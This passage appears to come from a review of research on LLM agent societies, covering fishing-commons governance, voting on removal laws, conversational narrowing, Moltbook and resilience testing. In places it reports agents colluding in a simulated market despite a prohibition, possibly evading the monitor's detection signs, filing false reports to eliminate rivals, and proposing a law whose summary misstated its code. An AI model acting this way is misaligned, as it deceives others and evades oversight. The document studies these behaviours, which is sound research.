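It isn't clear how much of the benefit under abundance came from the laws themselves. The prompt that invites proposals also explains how the lake regrows and how much each agent needs, so agents may have fished better because drafting a law made them do the arithmetic. An experimenter could test this by letting agents write and vote on laws that never take effect.

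### Two routes to the same score

In the lake that shrinks to 56, Rehm then changed one feature at a time. In one condition, the agents used extended reasoning before they proposed laws and voted. In another, the treasury started with 100 units. In the third, one agent ruled alone and could enact any valid law without a vote. The last column below shows the total number of survivors divided by the number of runs that reached round 12.

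| Condition | Successes | Runs that reached round 12 with anyone alive | Survivors per such run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2.3 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 1.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 2.2 |
| Starting treasury | 11 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4.3 |
| Single ruler | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 1.7 |

Reasoning and the treasury both had a 27.5% success rate, but that rate doesn't show how many agents each one saved. All 11 successes with reasoning came after the group had removed members, while the group kept all five members in 10 of the 11 successes with the treasury.

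The treasury works because the lake's shortfall is small. At a capacity of 56, the lake yields 28 units per round and five agents need 35, so the treasury has to add only 7. At that rate, 100 units would last 14 rounds, longer than the run.

The environment never distributes anything by itself, so the agents have to pass a law to do it. In nine of the 40 treasury runs they passed no laws, and none of those runs succeeded. All 11 successes came from three models. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each.

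A welfare law can fail even after it is enacted. A Mistral Small 4 group enacted one that added money to poor agents' accounts without deducting it from the treasury. The law passed its test because no agent was poor at the time, so the faulty lines never ran. Once an agent needed help, the environment would cancel the payment because it created resources from nothing. A designer can catch such errors by testing each law in a simulated famine as well as in the current state.

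A community could also build its own reserve, but only early on. Suppose the lake's capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and then 56. In each of the first three rounds, the agents need to leave only enough fish to refill the next round's smaller lake. After eating their 35 units, they can save 22.5, then 15, then 7, for a total of 44.5, which covers six rounds of the later shortfall. Once capacity has fallen to 56, the lake produces no surplus to save.

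Extended reasoning mainly changed how agents voted on removal laws. Rehm writes that it raised both the number proposed and their chance of passing, but the number proposed rose only from 147 to 156. The number that passed rose from five to 47, although GPT-5.4 Nano alone accounts for 29 of those.

In the single-ruler condition, one agent made laws without a vote, and the results varied by model. Under majority rule, Qwen 3.5 122B agents proposed 50 removal laws, passed none of them and failed in all five runs. As sole rulers, they enacted all seven removal laws they wrote, and four of five runs succeeded. Rulers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano never wrote a removal law, and all their runs failed. Sole rulers also passed slightly fewer laws overall than majorities did, so the condition doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

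### Laws that fail at the vote

Agents drafted removal laws but rarely passed them. The table covers the 2,171 valid proposals that groups made under ordinary majority rule across the three lakes. The remaining 2.5% are other kinds of law.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victims listed on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
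| Removal, with no victim listed | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The last row exists because the ballot lists only what a law would change immediately. If a law requires some members to leave when the stock falls below a certain level, and the stock is still above that level, the ballot lists no removals.

To find out whether this affects votes, Rehm took a removal law from one of the runs and put it to agents of all eight models in 2,382 separate ballots. The versions differed in whether the removal would happen at once or only if the stock fell to 10. When the ballot named the victim of an immediate removal, 8% voted yes. When the removal was deferred, 55% did. A follow-up separated the timing from the naming:

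| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred removal | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delay made a larger difference than naming the victim, which mattered mostly when the victim was the voter. Naming the voter reduced their approval of a deferred removal from 54% to 15%, while naming somebody else reduced it only from 56% to 51%.

These percentages are shares of individual votes, and a majority rule can magnify the gap between them. If five agents decided independently, a law with 8.3% support would pass about 0.5% of the time, and one with 54.7% support would pass about 59% of the time. But agents on the same model don't decide independently. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, approved the deferred law on all 60 ballots and the named, immediate one on none. When voters are that similar, a law's chance of passing is close to its share of individual votes.

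Misunderstanding of the law doesn't explain the effect of delay. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead of a summary, approval fell for both versions, but 35% still supported the deferred one, compared with 4% for the other.

The votes also don't show that agents have a fixed willingness to make sacrifices. In a separate test with a different law, under fatal scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own removal. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also promised the group's survival as a reward for sacrifice, so it combined an appeal to values with an incentive.

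### How long a removal can wait

A removal law can save the group only if it takes effect while the lake still holds enough to support the remaining agents. In the doubling lake, a group that needs D units per round can live off the lake only if the stock is at least 2D. Each agent needs 7 units per round, so n agents need a stock of at least 14n. Five agents need 70, which is more than the lake's capacity of 56. Four need exactly 56, so removing one of the five is enough only while the lake is full.

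If five agents without savings keep trying to catch 35 units per round, the number that must leave rises quickly:

| Rounds of delay at a capacity of 56 | Stock | Agents the lake can support | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Too late |

Near the end of a run, the threshold is too strict because the agents no longer need to preserve the lake. A full lake can feed all five agents for the last two rounds without a removal. Savings also give the group more time.

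One of Rehm's runs came close to the third row. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed that, whenever the stock was below 28, the group should shrink to the number the lake could support. Two agents would need a stock of 28, so the formula kept only one. The law named four of the five agents for removal, including the one that proposed it. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four named agents voted for it. This was the only run under ordinary majority rule and fatal scarcity that reached round 12 without anyone starving.

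The summary of that law described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been active. All five had been active from the start, so in effect the survivor was whoever came first on the list. Voters saw only the summary and the names.

The outcome in such cases can also depend on the voting threshold. Under the 70% rule that Akkil and colleagues used in Emergence World, a proposal with three votes out of five would have failed.

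The records fit the idea that early removal works better, but there are few of them. All seven runs with a first removal in rounds 0 to 2 (Rehm numbers rounds from zero) succeeded, compared with only one of the six with a first removal in round 6 or later. If five agents had caught 35 units every round, at most 14 fish would have been left by round 6.

Rehm warns that groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway. The definition of success adds another bias, because a run has already failed if an agent starves before the first removal. Some late removals therefore had no chance of counting as successes. A cleaner test would save a simulated world with a capacity of 56, remove one agent when the stock is 56, 50 or 42, and compare the outcomes.

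Groups that passed their first law earlier were also more likely to avoid starvation. Among the runs under fatal scarcity that reached round 12 with a voting system, nobody starved in 20 of the 26 that passed a law in the first round, or in four of the 12 that first passed one in the next two rounds. At least one agent starved in all three runs that passed their first law later or never passed one. This comparison has the same selection problem.

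Deferring a removal law makes it easier to pass but can make it useless. The deferred law in Rehm's ballots takes effect at a stock of 10, when the lake can't sustain even one agent. A higher trigger can work. In one run with extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a law, again by three votes to two, that removed members once the stock fell below 60% of capacity. The law removed one member a round later, and nobody starved. But at a capacity of 56, that trigger is 33.6, which is too low for the lake to sustain the remaining four agents, so savings or other laws must have helped.

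The full lake in the table is empty after three rounds, but other resources leave agents more time to make rules. In the high-demand condition of *Draining the Energy Commons*, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the first empty night came around rounds 14 to 20. Those agents had no way to make rules, but with one they would have had at least seven rounds to act between the first sign of overuse and an empty reserve.

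### Voted norms and imitation

Groups can also coordinate without binding laws. Gupta and colleagues studied ten agents that share a lake where the fish stock grows logistically, at a rate of 0.2 in a harsh version and 0.6 in a rich one. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. The prompt doesn't explain this relation, so agents have to infer it from their own and others' results.

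Every agent starts with a short altruistic or selfish maxim, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". After fishing, it may punish another agent by reducing that agent's payoff. It then revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote, and the winning policy goes into every agent's prompt for the next round. An agent can ignore the policy, though others may punish it for doing so.

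Gupta and colleagues measure survival time as the first round t in which

R(t) ≤ R_min or N_alive(t) < N,

where R(t) is the stock, R_min is a minimum level, N is the starting number of agents and N_alive(t) is the number still alive. A group therefore "collapses" when its first member starves, even if the other nine have plenty of fish. Runs ended after 50 rounds at the latest, so the longest ones are censored.

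To find out which mechanism mattered, the researchers tested groups with social learning (seeing how others fared and imitating the successful), the voted norm, both, or neither. They ran each of these four combinations 180 times, across DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both lakes, and selfish, mixed and altruistic groups. They report means for three combinations and an overall mean of 21.0, which implies about 23.0 for the fourth.

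| | No voted norm | Voted norm |
|---|---|---|
| No social learning | 16.2 rounds | 27.1 rounds |
| Social learning | 17.6 rounds | 23.0 rounds |

The voted norm made a larger difference than social learning, adding about 11 rounds without social learning and five with it. Social learning added about one round on its own but subtracted four when the group also had a norm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy others that overfish and do well in the short run. Their significance tests compare each combination with an overall average that includes it, which makes the p-values hard to interpret, so the means are a better guide.

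The benefit also depended on the model. With a voted norm and no social learning, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models. Groups with selfish maxims lasted 38.2 rounds in this condition, longer than average. This may partly reflect the definition of collapse, because altruistic groups in the rich lake sometimes fished so little that a member starved.

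Groups can reach the same norm at very different times. In sample policies from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both started by recommending full effort. The DeepSeek-R1 agents had cut it to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o agents recommended at most 0.9 in round 10, 0.8 in round 20 and 0.6 only in round 30. In a harsher lake, the GPT-4o agents might have run out of resources before round 30.

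### Stated rules and enforced rules

The norms that agents vote for in this experiment are sentences in a prompt, whereas the environment in Rehm's fishery runs laws as code, whether or not the agents agree with them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) similarly says that software in older multi-agent systems enforced norms "much like the laws of physics", while LLM agents are mostly given norms in natural language.

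The most direct comparison between prohibiting harmful behavior and enforcing the prohibition comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two LLM-run firms decide how much of two products to make. The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. In 90 runs without a rule against this, 50% ended in severe collusion. When the prompt prohibited it, 44.4% did, and the average level of collusion rose for GPT-5 Mini. When a program monitored the market and punished suspicious patterns, the share fell to 5.6%. The program first issued warnings, then fined firms 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend them.

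The researchers explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the monitor detects it and escalates, and S is the expected loss from the punishment. If collusion brings in an extra 100 per round and the monitor detects and escalates it half the time, the punishment has to cost at least 200. A prohibition without a penalty sets S to zero, so it can't deter a firm that cares only about profit.

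The size of the effect may be misleading, because the researchers measured collusion using the same two signs the monitor looked for, concentrated markets and specialised firms. Firms might have avoided those signs while coordinating in some other way. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines may account for part of that.

Agents can also react very differently to the same stated rules. According to Fortune (2026), the peaceful Claude population and the violent Gemini population in Emergence World had the same laws against theft, property destruction and deception.

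But rules can sometimes help without enforcement. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the original fishing simulation. Candidates proposed a harvest policy, and each agent still chose its own catch after the vote. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. The leader also saw what every agent had caught and reported on it to the group, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

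These results are compatible if agents break rules for different reasons. A fishing group that wants to preserve its lake mainly needs to agree on a catch limit, which a leader or a vote can set. The firms in the market already knew what the rule required and earned more by breaking it.

A cooperative group can still fail if one outsider doesn't cooperate. In the fishing simulation in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy agent emptied the lake within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the others. When a majority could vote to return that agent's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

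Because of the threshold, returning the fish can matter more than punishing the offender. Suppose a lake with a capacity of 100 is full, four agents take 7 units each, and a fifth takes 40. The remaining 32 units double to 64, which is below the 70 that five agents need. A fine paid into the treasury leaves the lake at 64. If the fifth agent instead returns the 33 units it took beyond its need, 65 remain and the lake refills completely.

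Agents can also misuse enforcement. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that when any report led to immediate removal, badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of compliant competitors.

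## Recognising breakdown in a population that stays alive

When a fishing group fails to agree on workable rules, the fish stock or the number of survivors eventually falls. Other failures affect neither. Every agent can stay alive while the group repeats the same few ideas, or posts all day without answering one another. A headcount can't detect this because it includes every agent that is able to act, whatever the agent does. In Emergence World, for instance, the headcount did not reveal that the GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

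### Measuring variety of meaning

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three copies of a language model into a conversation without a task. They told each agent in its prompt that it existed in an infinite space with no rules and could do anything it wanted. The agents spoke in random order each round and saw recent messages along with older ones retrieved from memory. The main experiment consisted of three 1,000-round runs for each of five models. Most tests of possible remedies used three 200-round runs per model and condition.

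To compare meanings, the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. If eₜ is the embedding of the t-th block of ten rounds, the conversation's distance from its start is

Dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁).

The distance is 0 if the two blocks point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Applying the same formula to two separate runs at the same round shows whether independent conversations diverge.

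Dₜ alone can't show narrowing, because it is zero at the start by definition and stays high if a conversation jumps to a new subject and never leaves it. Kong and colleagues therefore also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of texts contains. Ten texts with the same meaning score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. If five make one point and five make an unrelated one, the score is 2.

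### Narrow from the start

Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the start was 0.192. When the researchers gave models six questions from Reddit and compared equal amounts of text, the human threads moved further from their starting point than the models' conversations did, averaging 0.507 compared with 0.367. Twenty consecutive snippets contained about 11 distinct meanings in the human threads and five in the models' conversations. The human threads had more contributors, but adjusting for this removed only about a quarter of the gap in the Vendi score, a measure of diversity.

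The decline within a run is much smaller. Ten short snippets contained 7.2 distinct meanings in the first third of a run and 7.0 in the last third. A separate method based on word counts showed a clearer change, from 2.4 topics per block in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. So the conversations were narrow almost from the beginning and then narrowed further, whereas the word "collapse" suggests that they started out richer.

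Counting new words would have hidden the problem, because in the last 200 rounds the agents still introduced 0.7 new words per 100, twice as many as random draws from each run's own vocabulary would produce.

### Which interventions helped

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention. The table shows how some of them changed the two distances, with ranges where the researchers tested several models. Positive numbers mean more variety.

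| Change | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models in one conversation | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| Prompt that forbids earlier topics | +0.019 to +0.089 | −0.054 to 0.000 |
| Prompt with brainstorming roles | −0.112 to −0.024 | −0.215 to −0.062 |
| More varied selection of memories | −0.071 to +0.033 | −0.193 to −0.034 |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | −0.034 | −0.106 |
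| Very random word choice (temperature 2) | −0.145 to +0.007 | −0.340 to +0.019 |
| Training that rewards variety | +0.403 | +0.259 |

None of them reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense, but the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from the prompt that forbids earlier topics. With that prompt, the distance from the start rose in all four models. The largest increase, 0.089 for GPT-4-mini, is large compared with that model's usual distance of roughly 0.12. Three runs per condition could easily miss a real improvement. The prompt also brought separate runs slightly closer together in three of the four models, so it may have sent them all in a similar new direction.

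The brainstorming prompt made things worse in every model, although it assigned one agent to prevent premature consensus. It also cast all three agents as AI researchers, which narrowed their subject from the start.

Very random word choice enlarged one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but the text broke into fragments that resembled one another more than ordinary conversation did. The training also produced nonsense, and it moved conversations far from their start, but mostly early on. When measured from the second block of ten rounds instead of the first, the gain was only 0.094, which could be chance. The distance between runs also rose, because each run settled into different nonsense. Researchers who rely on a variety score therefore also need to read some of the text.

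Switching off long-term memory in GPT-4-mini lowered both distances. Combining three models produced a late distance of 0.249, between the values for DeepSeek-V3 alone (0.219) and Phi-4 alone (0.405).

A single agent's conversation with itself also narrowed, so narrowing doesn't require pressure from a group. Kong and colleagues suspect that the models keep returning to whatever already dominates the conversation. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing mostly to how agents interact. When its groups wrote research proposals, growing from three agents to seven raised the number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups of junior researchers produced 8.1 distinct ideas, compared with 4.7 for interdisciplinary groups of experts. Both explanations can be true if a model narrows by itself and the group's structure strengthens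 or weakens that tendency.

### A forum where agents rarely answer

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by writing varied text that nobody responds to. The main example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the forum's average content soon stopped changing, though individual posts stayed different from one another and new words kept replacing old ones. But agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with.

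In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of breakdown as a loss of higher-order interaction, in which at least three agents interact at once rather than in separate pairs. For example, five agents that settle a catch limit in one meeting can all react to the same objection, which they can't do in ten private conversations between pairs.

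The researchers analysed 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments from January to March 2026. The forum had 1.6 million registered agents, but only 174,458 appear in these records, and 93.5% of posts got no reply. Lu and colleagues treated everyone who took part in a thread within the same hour as one group. For groups of three or more, they calculated

H = 1 − Δ/(2d),

where d is the average number of groups that the members belong to across the forum, and Δ is the average difference between two members. If three members belong to four groups each, H is 1. If they belong to one, one and ten, then d is 4, Δ is 6 and H is 0.25. The average was 0.413 on Moltbook, 0.524 on Reddit and 0.691 for face-to-face contacts at a conference.

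This measures how equally active the members are, not whether they interact. Three equally active agents that each leave an unrelated remark under a post score 1, while a busy agent and two newcomers in a real debate score 0.25. A low average does mean that a few very active agents dominate. The clearest sign of a loss over time is the weekly share of groups with three or more members, which fell from 79% to 37% and then settled between 42% and 51%.

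Reply chains are more direct evidence. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that 6.4% of Moltbook comments belonged to a nested exchange, compared with 66.3% in matched Reddit communities. Moltbook agents almost never corrected themselves or each other after a challenge. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 0.16% of posts attracted 52.8% of all comments, mostly short formulaic replies from a handful of bots. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the median agent contributed four posts or comments, while the three busiest together contributed nearly 2.2 million.

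These figures show that Moltbook had little conversation, but not that it once had more. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged* and Lu and colleagues both compare it with human networks that differ from it in design as well as in membership. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Moltbook's feed and ranking could explain the lack of conversation, and that researchers would need a second agent platform to separate the effect of the design from that of the agents.

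### Does the loss make groups perform worse?

Lu and colleagues argue that the shape of the network limits what agents can achieve together. They rely mainly on 1,040 simulations of simple rule-following agents, in which a new norm spreads either through pairs or through groups. In pairs, an agent adopts the norm with probability 0.05 when it meets an adopter. In groups of three, it adopts the norm only if both other members already have.

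With 15% initial adopters, the norm reached 97% of agents in groups of three. With 5%, it reached only 2% in groups of three but 91% in pairs. The rule explains the sudden change in groups, because the chance that two random partners have both adopted the norm is 0.25% when 5% of agents have adopted it and 2.25%, nine times as high, when 15% have. So in this model, a norm that starts with few adopters spreads better through pairs, and group interaction blocks it. This is evidence that network structure matters, but not that a society without groups must perform worse.

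The researchers then tested 22 language models in different group structures. They decided who met whom and set H to zero for pairs, so H was the same for every model when agents met in pairs. Even with the structure fixed, behaviour depended heavily on the model. Under identical conditions, almost no GLM-5 agents adopted the proposed norm, while almost all GPT-5.4 agents did.

None of these experiments measured how well a group solves a problem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the link to collective intelligence a prediction. Norm adoption is also a questionable measure of performance, because a forum where every agent writes in the same approved format would score perfectly on adoption, but Kong and colleagues might consider it a collapse.

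### Can a settled population get out?

Neither kind of breakdown is absorbing under the rules of the world, because agents can change the subject or answer a post at any time. They stay in breakdown because of their policy π. Even the policy rarely makes escape impossible, since a model that picks its words partly at random has some chance of producing something new. The exception is a model that always picks the most likely word and uses only a fixed-length window of text. If the same window recurs exactly, the conversation cycles forever.

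Falling variety within a run is evidence only of convergence. To test whether the converged state is hard to leave, an experimenter has to let the run settle, disturb it by adding new information, adding new members or clearing the memory, and then check whether variety returns and lasts.

Kong and colleagues came close with GPT-4-mini. Every 30 rounds they added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts, and each time the conversation shifted briefly and then returned. But they never stored the passages in memory, so the agents had little new material to use afterwards. The memory experiment doesn't fill this gap, because it switched memory off for the whole run instead of clearing it midway.

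The most direct test used a single model that repeatedly continued its own text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) inserted new text into such loops and checked whether they were outside their original cluster of similar texts at the end of 30 steps. When the model's input was limited to the last 12,000 characters, 400 tokens of new text left the loop outside its original cluster in about 36% of runs. When the input included the full history, 400 tokens did so in about 50% of runs and 1,500 tokens in 75–80%. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, since two undisturbed copies of the same loop ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

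Those loops were clearly not in an absorbing state, and what the model could remember strongly affected whether they escaped. But a loop that leaves one cluster may get stuck in another. Kaplanski measured where the text ended up, not whether it became more varied.

None of these studies added new members to a population that had already settled. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that debates between two copies of a model end in a region typical of that model, and that a different partner shifts the endpoint, but that partner was present from the first turn. In the story-writing networks of *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), the groups that combined people and AI were also mixed from the start. They began with less variety than AI-only groups and finished with more. *Convergence of Outputs When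 Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that conversations became repetitive and stayed so, but left outside intervention to future work.

An experimenter could save a settled conversation and continue it in five copies. One continues unchanged, one gets new information in its memory, one gets a newcomer running on the same model, one gets a newcomer running on a different model, and one restarts with an empty memory. The follow-up should last well over 50 rounds, because a fresh conversation can settle quickly. In Kong and colleagues' runs, a curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted the distance from the start at round 1,000 with an average error of 0.06.

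### Agreement or a finished conversation

Convergence can also be a success. Agents that have found the right catch limit should stop proposing others, and agents that have answered a question have no reason to keep discussing it. Chen and colleagues saw something like this within single sessions, where the group's general direction stabilised while its ideas spread out around it. The range of proposals was narrow only when pooled across many sessions.

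If a population has a task, researchers can use its results to tell progress from stagnation. In the word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), guesses by human groups and mixed human-AI groups became less varied over time, probably because they were getting closer to the target. Guesses by AI-only groups were the least varied, with 37% unique compared with 58% in mixed groups, yet their scores stayed relatively low, so they had stopped exploring without finding the answer.

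Kong and colleagues' agents had no task, so no score can show whether they broke down. Agreement between agents is unlikely to explain the repetition, because an agent on its own also settled into it, and reducing another model's tendency to agree by 58% didn't help. But the agents may have run out of things to say, since they had to speak every round and a person forced to continue for 1,000 rounds would repeat things too.

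Letting agents stay silent or end the conversation would remove some of that filler. The experimenter could then give them a new question. If they develop it, the earlier conversation had probably just finished. Agents that are stuck would soon steer it back to the old theme. New material isn't enough to pass this test, because noise is also new, which is why *TerraLingua* doesn't treat novelty alone as a sign of open-endedness.

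## Measuring resilience and recovery

Saving a settled conversation and continuing it in several copies is one case of a test that works for any simulated population. An experimenter damages a saved world by a known amount, lets many copies of it run on, and counts how many recover:

1. Write down the disturbance (such as "half the fish die in one round"), the outcome that counts as recovery, how long that outcome has to hold, and a deadline.
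2. Run the world several times without a disturbance, and save its complete state at fixed times.
3. Continue some copies of each saved state without a shock, as a baseline.
4. Continue other copies of the same states after shocks of increasing size, with many copies for each size.
5. For each size, report separately how many copies died out, how many recovered by the deadline, and how long recovery took.

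### Resilience to what

Which agents look resilient can depend on the disturbance. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in a world of apple trees. After some of the apples vanished, the reinforcement-learning agents generally scored higher. When two greedy bots temporarily joined the group, the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three versions of the test, apparently because they changed how they harvested after the bots left.

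Whether the disturbance is still going on also matters. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with learning agents that control robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. They define robustness as performance during a disturbance, and resilience as performance from a damaged starting state after the disturbance has ended. Some agents coped with constant noise but failed from unusual starting states, often because they had rarely met such states in training, while others did the reverse. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not carry over to others, so a simulated population that survives a famine may still collapse when an agent that steals joins it.

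Recovery is desirable only if the system was working well before the disturbance. The conversations that Kong and colleagues disturbed were highly resilient when measured by speed of return, but they returned to repetition. Schweitzer describes the same pattern in failed states and corrupt administrations, which perform badly but are hard to dislodge.

### What a saved state must contain

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), which describes a method for testing single agents, lists the contents of a restartable snapshot: the full conversation history, the state of the agent and its tools, the simulator's context and the random seed. A snapshot of a society also needs to include its map, resources, laws, unfinished votes and undelivered messages. If a snapshot leaves out the agents' memories, for example, the test measures the effects of memory loss together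 with those of the intended shock.

Even a complete snapshot doesn't guarantee an exact replay. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a rerun of a simulation that had stopped because of a technical error. The rerun used the same model, prompts and random seeds, but it differed from the original even in the part that the original had completed. The researchers therefore stored it as a separate attempt and didn't join the two.

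This is why step 3 needs several undisturbed copies rather than just the original run. If 7 of 20 shocked copies and 4 of 20 undisturbed copies die out by the deadline, the shock accounts for only about three of the seven extinctions among the shocked copies.

The saved states should come from several separate runs, because 20 copies of one state aren't 20 independent societies. If the agents had already passed a good law when the experimenter saved the world, every copy starts with that law. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran a society ten times from the same starting conditions and archived the agents at 11 checkpoints in each run, which would provide such a range of states.

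Branching is practical even with large populations. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes an evacuation simulator with 12,278 LLM agents in which planners can change the scenario during a run and compare the resulting branches. It stays fast because it calls the language model only when an agent's situation changes, and because the agents have no long-term memory. A simulation of a society whose laws and grudges build up over weeks couldn't leave out that memory. Emergence World keeps such a history, and Akkil and colleagues write that it can stage sudden scarcity, infrastructure failures and agents that go rogue.

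### Shocks of different sizes

The earlier fishing model illustrates step 4. At a fixed harvest of 7.5, the stock is stable at 75 but keeps shrinking once it falls below 25. Suppose recovery means a return to at least 70.

| Fish lost | Stock after the shock | Periods until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 7 |
| 30 | 45 | 13 |
| 45 | 30 | 22 |
| 60 | 15 | Never (the stock runs out in the fifth period) |

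*How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2017) derives several measures from a single set of shocks like this one. If the four shock sizes are equally likely, the probability of recovery is 3/4, and the probability of recovery within 15 periods is 1/2. The smallest tested loss that prevents recovery is 60 fish, and the smallest that prevents recovery within 15 periods is 45.

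These numbers depend on which shocks the experimenter tries. The true limit is a loss of 50 fish, so the widely spaced shock sizes make the stock look sturdier than it is. Very small shocks wouldn't reveal the limit. Lundström illustrates this with three balls resting on stands that have the same shape near the ball but end at different distances from it. A slight nudge gives the same result on all three, but a harder push would knock the ball off one stand and not another.

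A deadline can also come too early, because systems can linger near the boundary between two outcomes (*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, 2016). For instance, a stock of 26 fish takes more than 30 periods to get back to 70, so a test that ends after 20 periods should record the outcome as undecided.

In this model the same shock always has the same result. With LLM agents, some copies may die and others recover after an identical shock, so each row of the table would need its own recovery probability.

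### Human groups and GPT-4 agents under the same shocks

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* compares human groups with groups of GPT-4 agents. Both picked apples from six trees. Apples regrew faster on fuller trees, and a tree disappeared permanently once it had no apples left. A bot that harvested greedily was present throughout. The researchers also removed apples one, two or three times per episode, taking each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, for nine conditions in total. Groups played with or without communication. When communication was allowed, people sent short voice messages and GPT-4 agents wrote messages of up to 50 words.

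Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups, and communication improved the human groups' scores only slightly. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents did much worse as the shocks became more severe. With communication, they held up in several intermediate conditions but still did badly when shocks were both frequent and large.

Human and GPT-4 groups obtained apples at similar rates, but the GPT-4 groups typically used up all the apples within the 250 steps of an episode. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 agents tended to take the last apples on a tree, which people tended to leave. Human groups later played for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth and still kept about 60% of the trees.

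The gap may have narrowed since, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models do much better in the fishing benchmark GovSim. Another problem is that every group faced the shocks in order from mildest to most severe, and both people and agents could carry lessons forward. The scores for severe shocks therefore include the effects of practice, which a random order would have spread over all conditions.

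### How the resilience score works

For each indicator of well-being, such as the number of apples, the score is

ρ = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b).

Here t is the step when the shock occurs, a is the time from the shock to the worst point, and b is the time from then to the end of the recovery period. F and G compare the group's performance in those two phases with a baseline. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the group did as well as the baseline.

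The printed formula doesn't give that result. It defines F and G as integrals of relative performance over each phase, so a group that exactly matches the baseline has F = a and G = b. With a shock at step 20, a worst point at step 40 and an end at step 100, that group would score (20 + 20² + 60²)/100 = 40.2.

The original method by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues avoids this. It divides the group's total in each phase by the baseline's total, so both terms equal 1 at the baseline. If the baseline is constant, F and G are time averages. In the 1,000-step test, the human scores with communication are all above 0.79. These scores fit this version, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

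In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) print the same integrals. They use the score to rank runs, then learn rewards for new agents from the ranked runs. If their program also used the integrals as printed, each phase would count in proportion to the square of its length, which could change the ranking and give the new agents the wrong rewards.

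The comparison between people and GPT-4 agents also uses one shared baseline for all groups, calculated from their median performance. Suppose one group normally keeps 40 apples and another 10, and the shared baseline is 25. If a shock leaves the first group with 30 apples and the second with its usual 10, they score 1.2 and 0.4, although only the first group lost anything. These scores show which group has more after the shock, but measuring how much each group lost requires its own baseline.

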